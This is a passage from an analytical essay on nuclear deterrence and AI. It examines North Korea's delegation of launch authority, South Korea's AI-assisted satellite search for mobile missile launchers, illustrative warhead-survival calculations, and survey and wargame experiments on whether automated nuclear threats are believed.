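Article 89 also decentralises less than it first appears to. DW quotes a comment that the constitution now enshrines Kim's "exclusive right" to use nuclear weapons. This is partly right, because Kim holds all the authority until he chooses to share it. Bulin notes in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that Kim also appoints the members of the command organisation.

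Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, quotes the scholar Park Won-gon, who thinks the new provision could let a nuclear response proceed even if Kim could not make a decision. Under Article 89 alone, a response could proceed without Kim only if he had delegated his authority beforehand. The command organisation might also be meeting in the same bunker as Kim when the attack came. Article 89 does not mention missile crews, and as in Pakistan, when crews get the physical ability to fire matters more than who has the legal authority.

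### Whether Khamenei's death prompted the change

Some commentators connect the revision to the killing of Ali Khamenei in Iran just over three weeks earlier. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, told reporters that "Iran was the wake-up call", but accepted that the policy might be older. Bulin also cites the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

The motive is plausible, but there is little evidence for it beyond the timing. The order to retaliate automatically predates the war in Iran by more than three years. When Kim presented the law containing that order in 2022, he cited South Korea's plans for striking the North as a justification for his nuclear programme, so he already had a reason to prepare for decapitation.

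The delegation provision may also predate Khamenei's death. According to 38 North, the text probably combines amendments from several sessions of parliament between 2021 and 2026. The 2023 constitution did not mention nuclear command, so parliament must have added the provision after that.

North Korea's slowness to publish the text also counts against a link to Khamenei's death. If the government had wanted to warn its enemies after he died, it would have had good reason to announce the change at once, as it did with the 2022 law. Instead, foreigners first read the revised constitution when Seoul released it, and North Korea did not post it for more than seven months. Khamenei's death may well have made Kim more willing to delegate in a crisis, but the evidence that it led parliament to change the constitution is weak.

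### Mobile launchers and the Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so it has prepared a conventional response with three parts, known as the three-axis system. Under the Kill Chain, it would destroy North Korean missiles before launch if it saw signs of an attack. Missile defences would try to intercept any that North Korea fired. Under Massive Punishment and Retaliation, South Korea would strike the North's command headquarters as well as the source of the attack, as described in The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Minister Lee Jong-seop*.

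South Korea introduced the combined system after the North's fifth nuclear test in 2016, according to Shahnawaz (2025). Seoul has since raised the budget to 8.8 trillion won (about $5.8 billion), 21.3 per cent more than in 2025 (Herald Business, *Defense Security Command overhaul, service academy merger under review*).

North Korea defends against the Kill Chain mainly by spreading out its missiles and keeping them moving. It carries many of them on large trucks that can hide in tunnels or remote valleys. But the Institute for the Study of War notes that a launcher in a remote place may lose contact with central command and take no part in retaliation. A crew that stays in touch by radio may reveal its location. Hiding therefore protects the weapons from a counterforce attack but makes a decapitation strike more likely to succeed, unless someone near the launchers can order them to fire.

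Each side also plans to act before the other does. In a crisis, North Korean crews might move their launchers out of known bases only to protect them, but South Korea could mistake this for preparation to fire. If South Korea then prepared to strike, North Korea could decide that an attack on its command was imminent, which its law treats as a ground for using nuclear weapons. Lee notes that North Korea has a weak early-warning system, so its leaders would be making that decision with poor information.

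### How AI could help to find launchers

In April 2026 South Korea completed a network of five military reconnaissance satellites. One takes ordinary and infrared images, and the other four use radar, which works at night and through cloud. They can photograph a given target about every two hours, according to Asia Today's *‘대북 킬체인의 눈’ 425 위성 전력화 완료*. But North Korean crews need only 30 to 40 minutes to prepare a missile for launch.

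More satellites would shorten the gap. South Korea plans to add about 20 small satellites and 40 even smaller ones by 2030, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea nears completion of five-satellite network to monitor North Korea*. It wants to photograph each target at least every 30 minutes, which would produce far more images than analysts could examine by hand. The manufacturer Hanwha Systems says its AI can identify vehicles in radar images within seconds (The Korea Times' *Hanwha Systems unveils real-time space AI tech at Polish defense expo* (2026)). That claim about speed does not establish how often the software is right, or whether it can tell a missile launcher from a lorry of similar size.

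A hypothetical example shows the effect of AI separately from that of extra satellites. Suppose a launcher stands in the open for 35 minutes before it fires, and South Korea needs 20 minutes to decide and strike once it has identified the launcher. Human analysts take 10 minutes to find the launcher in an image, while AI takes almost no time. The strike arrives in time only if a satellite passes over within the launcher's first 5 minutes in the open when humans analyze the image, or within the first 15 when AI does.

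| Time between satellite passes | Chance of striking in time with human analysts | Chance of striking in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4% | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 17% | 50% |

AI triples the chance of success in this example, and the extra satellites quadruple it. Even with both, half the launchers fire first. The chance would be lower if North Korea predicted the satellites' orbits, because with two hours between passes, a crew could come out after one satellite had passed and fire before the next arrived.

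Drones and American satellites could fill some of these gaps, although the United States has restricted part of the intelligence it shares with South Korea. AI could also combine evidence such as tyre tracks, radio signals and the usual movements of support vehicles. It might narrow the search by learning which roads and tunnels can take a heavy launcher. But software cannot find a launcher that the sensors never recorded, such as one in a tunnel.

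Decoys make the search harder still. Suppose North Korea puts out 20 real launchers and 60 convincing copies, and the software correctly identifies 90 per cent of the launchers but also mistakes 30 per cent of the copies for real ones. It would report 36 targets, half of them copies. South Korea would need twice as many missiles to hit all 36 as to hit only the 18 real launchers among them, and two other real launchers would still escape. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but North Korea could respond with better copies. It also controls which launchers foreigners see in parades and tests, so it can influence the examples used to train the software.

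### How many warheads would survive

38 North estimates that North Korea had about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026. The next table compares an arsenal of 60 with the ten weapons that a newer nuclear state might have. It assumes that each launcher carries one warhead, that the attacker destroys every launcher it finds in time, and that finding one launcher does not help it find another.

| Share of launchers found in time | Expected survivors out of 10 | Chance that none of the 10 survive | Expected survivors out of 60 | Chance that none of the 60 survive |
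|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 12 | Almost zero |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |

As an attacker gets better at finding warheads, a small arsenal becomes vulnerable long before a larger one. If the attacker found 95 per cent of warheads and every strike hit, it would have a 60 per cent chance of destroying an entire arsenal of ten. With an arsenal of 60, it should expect three warheads to survive, any of which could destroy much of a city. If one strike in ten missed, the chance of destroying all ten warheads in the small arsenal would fall to 21 per cent.

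Missile defences would help the attacker. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, defences that stopped 80 per cent of the surviving missiles would cut the chance that at least one of the ten warheads reached its target from 65 to 18 per cent. With 60 warheads, the chance would still be 70 per cent.

As in the Perimeter example, the least realistic assumption is that launchers survive independently. A disguise that works against the AI once may work every time. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of finding every launcher and a 10 per cent chance of finding none, the average detection rate is still 90 per cent, but the attacker now has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the whole arsenal, whether it contains ten warheads or 60. An attacker would struggle to know in advance which kind of system it had, because it could not test it against an enemy's real wartime behaviour.

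In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2022), Panda called destroying all of North Korea's nuclear forces "already implausible" and expected it to get harder every year as the arsenal grew. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the arsenal has too. 38 North estimates that North Korea can produce material for another 7 to 18 weapons a year.

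### What a small arsenal is worth to a new nuclear state

For a government deciding whether to build a bomb, better counterforce makes the first few weapons less valuable and lengthens the period when the state risks being attacked. A new nuclear state used to have some reason to hope that its enemies would stop considering an attack once it had a handful of bombs. If it had ten and an enemy could probably find them all, it would have to survive until it had many more. Going from ten weapons to 60 would take about three to seven years at North Korea's estimated rate of production, and probably longer for a state with a new programme.

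This could discourage some governments from starting, but others might plan a larger arsenal from the beginning, which would cost more and be harder to hide. The effect also depends on the enemy, because South Korea and the United States have satellites and precise missiles that a poorly equipped neighbour lacks. That difference may shrink as companies sell the technology abroad. Hanwha first showed its system outside South Korea at an arms fair in Poland, and says it can be linked to the company's rocket launchers and howitzers.

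Even a weak arsenal can deter. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, an attacker facing ten warheads has a 65 per cent chance of leaving at least one intact, and few governments would risk losing a city on those odds in peacetime. They might take the risk if they believed the other side was about to fire anyway. The arsenal therefore loses the most value in a severe crisis, when its owner most needs it to deter.

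Delegation restores part of that value by making the surviving weapons more likely to be fired. Suppose it improves the chance of a launch order getting through as much as automation did in the Perimeter example, from 50 to 95 per cent. For a state with ten warheads facing a detection rate of 90 per cent, delegation then raises the chance of retaliation from 33 to 62 per cent. At a detection rate of 99 per cent, the chance rises only from 5 to 9 per cent, because there is usually nothing left to fire. Such a state would gain more from hiding its warheads better than from delegating launch authority.

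Each time the state delegates launch authority, it also risks a mistaken or unauthorised launch, whether or not an attack comes. If each crisis carried a 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one such launch in ten crises would be almost 10 per cent. North Korea's conditions for retaliation could make the risk higher, because a power cut, a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike might each appear to endanger the command system.

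## Experiments on automated threats and endangered command

There is little historical evidence on whether an enemy would believe a threat of automatic nuclear retaliation, such as the one in North Korea's law. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, and no leader is known to have used an automated launch system to win a crisis. Researchers have instead presented imaginary crises to politicians, officials and members of the public. None of these experiments tested whether a state without nuclear weapons would build them, so applying the results to proliferation requires an inference about what makes nuclear weapons worth having.

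### Tying one's hands

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably bring devastating retaliation. In the 1960s the American economist Thomas Schelling described how a leader might get around this with what he called a threat that leaves something to chance. If two climbers are tied together on a mountain and one threatens to jump unless the other gives in, the threat is not believable, since both would die. But if the climber making the threat moves towards the edge, the risk that both will fall goes up, and the other may give in to end it.

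A leader can also tie his own hands by giving up the ability to back down, like a driver who tears out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Public threats do this to some extent, because a leader who fails to carry one out loses face at home. Delegating launch authority to a field commander does it too, because the commander may be less cautious than the leader. But in both cases somebody must still choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that automated launch removes more of that choice, because a computer follows its program even if the result is national suicide. They accept that a leader's hands would never be completely tied, because people would still have to build the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it.

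### Whether people believe an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on the British public and on members of Parliament (MPs), and registered their predictions in advance. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other Russia's AI would fire automatically once early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence had confirmed the order in both versions, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

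Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross it. They also rated their support for crossing the line on a seven-point scale. The table shows how answers to the automated version differed from answers to the other version. Some of the figures for MPs come from the preprint, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

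| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher (p < 0.001) | Significantly higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower (p < 0.05) | Lower (not significant) | 9 points lower (p ≈ 0.02) |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |

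The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if automation had no effect. The first study's 12.3-point difference had a p-value below 0.001, which implies a 95 per cent range no wider than about 5 to 20 points. The public therefore found the automated threat clearly more believable. The first study told people that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024, and the difference in belief remained.

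Automation had a weaker effect on public support for crossing the line. In 2023, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it when launch was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. But overall support was between 42 and 47 per cent, and the 2024 study did not confirm that automation lowered it.

MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions, but they were less willing to cross the line when launch was automated. This result is fragile because the difference of nine percentage points amounts to about ten people in a sample of 117, and the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points. The nine-point figure also depends on reducing the seven-point scale to two categories, and on the full scale the difference was only 0.18 points. Schwartz and Horowitz tested three outcomes on the MPs and found a clear effect on one,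 which would fall just short of significance after a strict correction for multiple tests.

They suggest two reasons why MPs might back down even if they didn't find the threat more believable. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated version, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters if the threat was unprecedented. The experiment tested neither explanation. The estimate of 39 per cent is surprisingly low, because an MP who took the scenario literally should have thought a launch much more likely. Many probably doubted that the system would really fire.

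MPs have more influence on policy than the public, but public opinion can affect what politicians think. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Favourable public opinion made them more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary and made other countries' nuclear threats seem more credible to them.

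### What the threat costs the state that makes it

Schwartz and Horowitz expected an automated nuclear threat to make the British public more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons than a threat under human control would. The published article reports no significant difference on any of the three. Fear of Russia was already high and support for disarmament already low after any explicit nuclear threat, so there was little room for automation to raise fear or reduce support further.

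The preprint discusses in more detail a comparison that the published version mostly leaves to its appendix. Respondents first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Compared with that warning, explicit nuclear threats increased fear of Russia and support for significantly higher defence spending, and reduced support for disarmament. Explicit threats therefore provoke reactions that are bad for the threatening state, but automation does not seem to strengthen those reactions much. The threatening state also benefits more from explicitness than from automation. Among MPs, moving from the vague warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about twice what automation then added.

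The two versions also describe the design differently. The published article describes the first study as a comparison between two groups, while the preprint explains that everyone answered the questions twice, first after the vague warning and then after an explicit threat. MPs saw the vague warning and then both explicit threats in random order. Repeating the questions could have shown participants what the researchers were testing, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research finding that this rarely changes results. The p-value for the nine-point difference among MPs was about 0.01 in the preprint and 0.02 in the published article, which does not affect the conclusion.

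The surveys could not measure the most serious consequences the threatening state might face, such as sanctions, an attack on its forces or an actual accident. The public's greater fear of an accident could even help that state in a crisis by giving the other side another reason to back down, but the threatening state would face the same risk.

### Wargames with a vulnerable command system

Schwartz and Horowitz studied people receiving a threat, whereas *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to study people in charge of a nuclear arsenal. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 players in 115 teams took part, either online or in the United States, Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Most players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise.

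Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario but did not play against a live opponent.

The organisers told some teams, chosen at random, that the neighbour had a cyber weapon that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They also told these teams that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. Some teams, including about half of those with the weakness, had a similar weapon to use against the neighbour.

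| Team's position | Teams in the first and second scenarios | Nuclear alert in the first | Nuclear attack in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, with a cyber weapon | 30 and 26 | 38% | 11% |
| Not vulnerable, with a cyber weapon | 27 and 24 | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerable, without a cyber weapon | 30 and 23 | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28 and 24 | 28% | 0% |

Many strategists have worried that a state afraid of losing control of its weapons would fire them first. In the game, no team that had the command weakness but no cyber weapon did so. Among players on those teams, 60 per cent thought the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use in the first scenario, and 48 per cent in the second. The cyber weapon seems to have been more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to plan wider attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. The differences between groups in nuclear alert in the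 first scenario are weaker evidence, since they amount to about three teams per group and could easily be due to chance.

The weakness did lead some teams to loosen control of their weapons. One team planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the neighbour about the plan. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third would "emphasize dead hand orders", and a fourth would bring its command system to "an autonomous level".

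It is unclear how common such plans were. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to delegation or automation but give no count. The response form, printed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had boxes for sixteen actions, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but none for delegation or automation. Teams had to think of these themselves and write them in, so some that would have ticked a box for them may not have mentioned them. The four plans quoted above all came from the 60 teams with a vulnerable command system, so at least about 7 per cent of those teams made such plans.

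The evidence is weaker for automation than for delegation. Schneider and colleagues conclude that players were willing to remove humans from the launch decision. But the first two plans gave authority to commanders or nuclear sites, and the other two are too brief to show whether the team wanted a machine to decide. "Dead hand orders" could be standing instructions to officers, and an "autonomous" command system could be one disconnected from outside networks.

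Players also never experienced the main drawback of delegation, because no commander in the game fired by mistake and left a team to deal with the consequences. They didn't have to fear a coup either.

A small nuclear state might react differently from the evenly matched states in the game. According to Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), a follow-up on how the layout of command networks affects these risks, a slight hint that its command was vulnerable would be enough to make North Korea strike first. Players in the wargame showed restraint, but they had a large and varied arsenal. The follow-up also describes a trade-off in network design. A centralised network is efficient and easy to control, but an enemy can disable it by attacking a few points. A more dispersed network is harder to disable, but its complexity makes accidents more likely if it also carries conventional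 military traffic.

### From a more useful arsenal to the wish for one

If automation makes nuclear threats more effective, it raises the security benefit of a bomb, *B* in Debs and Monteiro's theory, and more governments might want one. The surveys support only the first step, that automation makes threats more effective, and they tested it with threats from Russia, which already had a large arsenal. A state with five or ten warheads might benefit less from announcing an automated threat, because its enemies might hope to destroy the weapons first.

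The experiment also removed doubt about whether the system was on by having intelligence agencies confirm it. A real government could be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, reply that a claim need not be certain to be effective, and that people may believe it more readily of an autocrat who distrusts the army. That is plausible, but they did not test how much people could doubt the claim before the effect disappeared. A general reputation for advanced AI may not be enough. In the wargames described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varying the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategy of the players, who were experienced national security professionals.

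Coercion may also have little to do with why most governments want a bomb. If Debs and Monteiro are right that only gravely threatened states have acquired one, those states probably wanted it mainly for protection. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. If so, automation would improve coercion, which nuclear weapons do badly. A frightened government might care much more about how automation affects retaliation after a decapitation strike, but the surveys did not test that.

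Even a government that wanted to coerce its neighbours would have to weigh the risk of an accident. Suppose automation makes a rival nine percentage points more likely to back down in a crisis but adds a 1 per cent chance of an accidental launch. Automation is then worthwhile only if winning the crisis is worth more than a ninth of the harm an accident would cause. Few disputes would meet that condition if the accident led to the capital's destruction. If the added risk were 0.1 per cent, the threshold would fall to a ninetieth, so a leader who was overconfident in the technology could easily decide to automate.

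The wargames also suggest that a weak command system will do less to discourage officials from seeking a bomb if they think they can solve the problem by delegating. In the second scenario, however, 82 per cent of teams that had a cyber weapon and no weakness of their own used it against the neighbour's nuclear command, as did 92 per cent of teams that had both the weapon and a weakness. A new nuclear state with a small arsenal and a centralised command would be a tempting target for such an attack, which lowers the arsenal's value.

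Another weakness of hypothetical scenarios is that nobody bears the consequences of a bad answer. Wargames reduce this problem somewhat by making people discuss a crisis for hours. Schneider and colleagues found that 97.5 per cent of wargame participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read it in a survey. Better understanding does not show that players would make the same choices in a real crisis.

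### A direct test

Sukin asked British respondents about investing in nuclear forces their country already had. An experiment on acquisition would need respondents from countries that could build a bomb but have not, such as South Korea and Poland. In a similar survey, researchers could ask them whether their government should start a weapons programme, and randomly vary how the future arsenal would be commanded.

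| Who could order retaliation | Chance that the order gets through |
|---|---|
| The leader, over links that an enemy could attack | 50% |
| The leader, over well-protected links | 95% |
| Field commanders who have lost contact with the leader | 95% |
| A machine, once the leader has switched it on | 95% |

Comparing responses to the machine version with responses to the vulnerable-links version would show the total effect of automation on support for a bomb. Comparing the machine version with the protected-links version would show whether automation has any effect beyond the reliability it provides. All four versions should state the likely cost of sanctions and the danger of a preventive attack, since South Korean support for a bomb fell sharply when researchers stated these explicitly. Half the respondents in each group should also read about the risk of an accidental launch.

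The experiment would need about 475 people per group, or 1,900 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 49 per cent. This is feasible for a survey of the public. Researchers could not recruit that many senior officials in one country, so each official would have to judge several versions in random order, as the MPs did.

A wargame could then test whether the preference survives discussion and opposition. Some teams would govern a state without nuclear weapons and choose over several turns between relying on an ally, building conventional forces, hedging and starting a weapons programme. Other teams would play its rival and decide whether to attack before the first bomb was ready. The organisers would roll dice to decide whether an accident happened, and would list delegation and automation among the options on the response form. If the rival attacked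 earlier whenever it learned of plans for automated launch, automation could make a bomb harder to get as well as more attractive.
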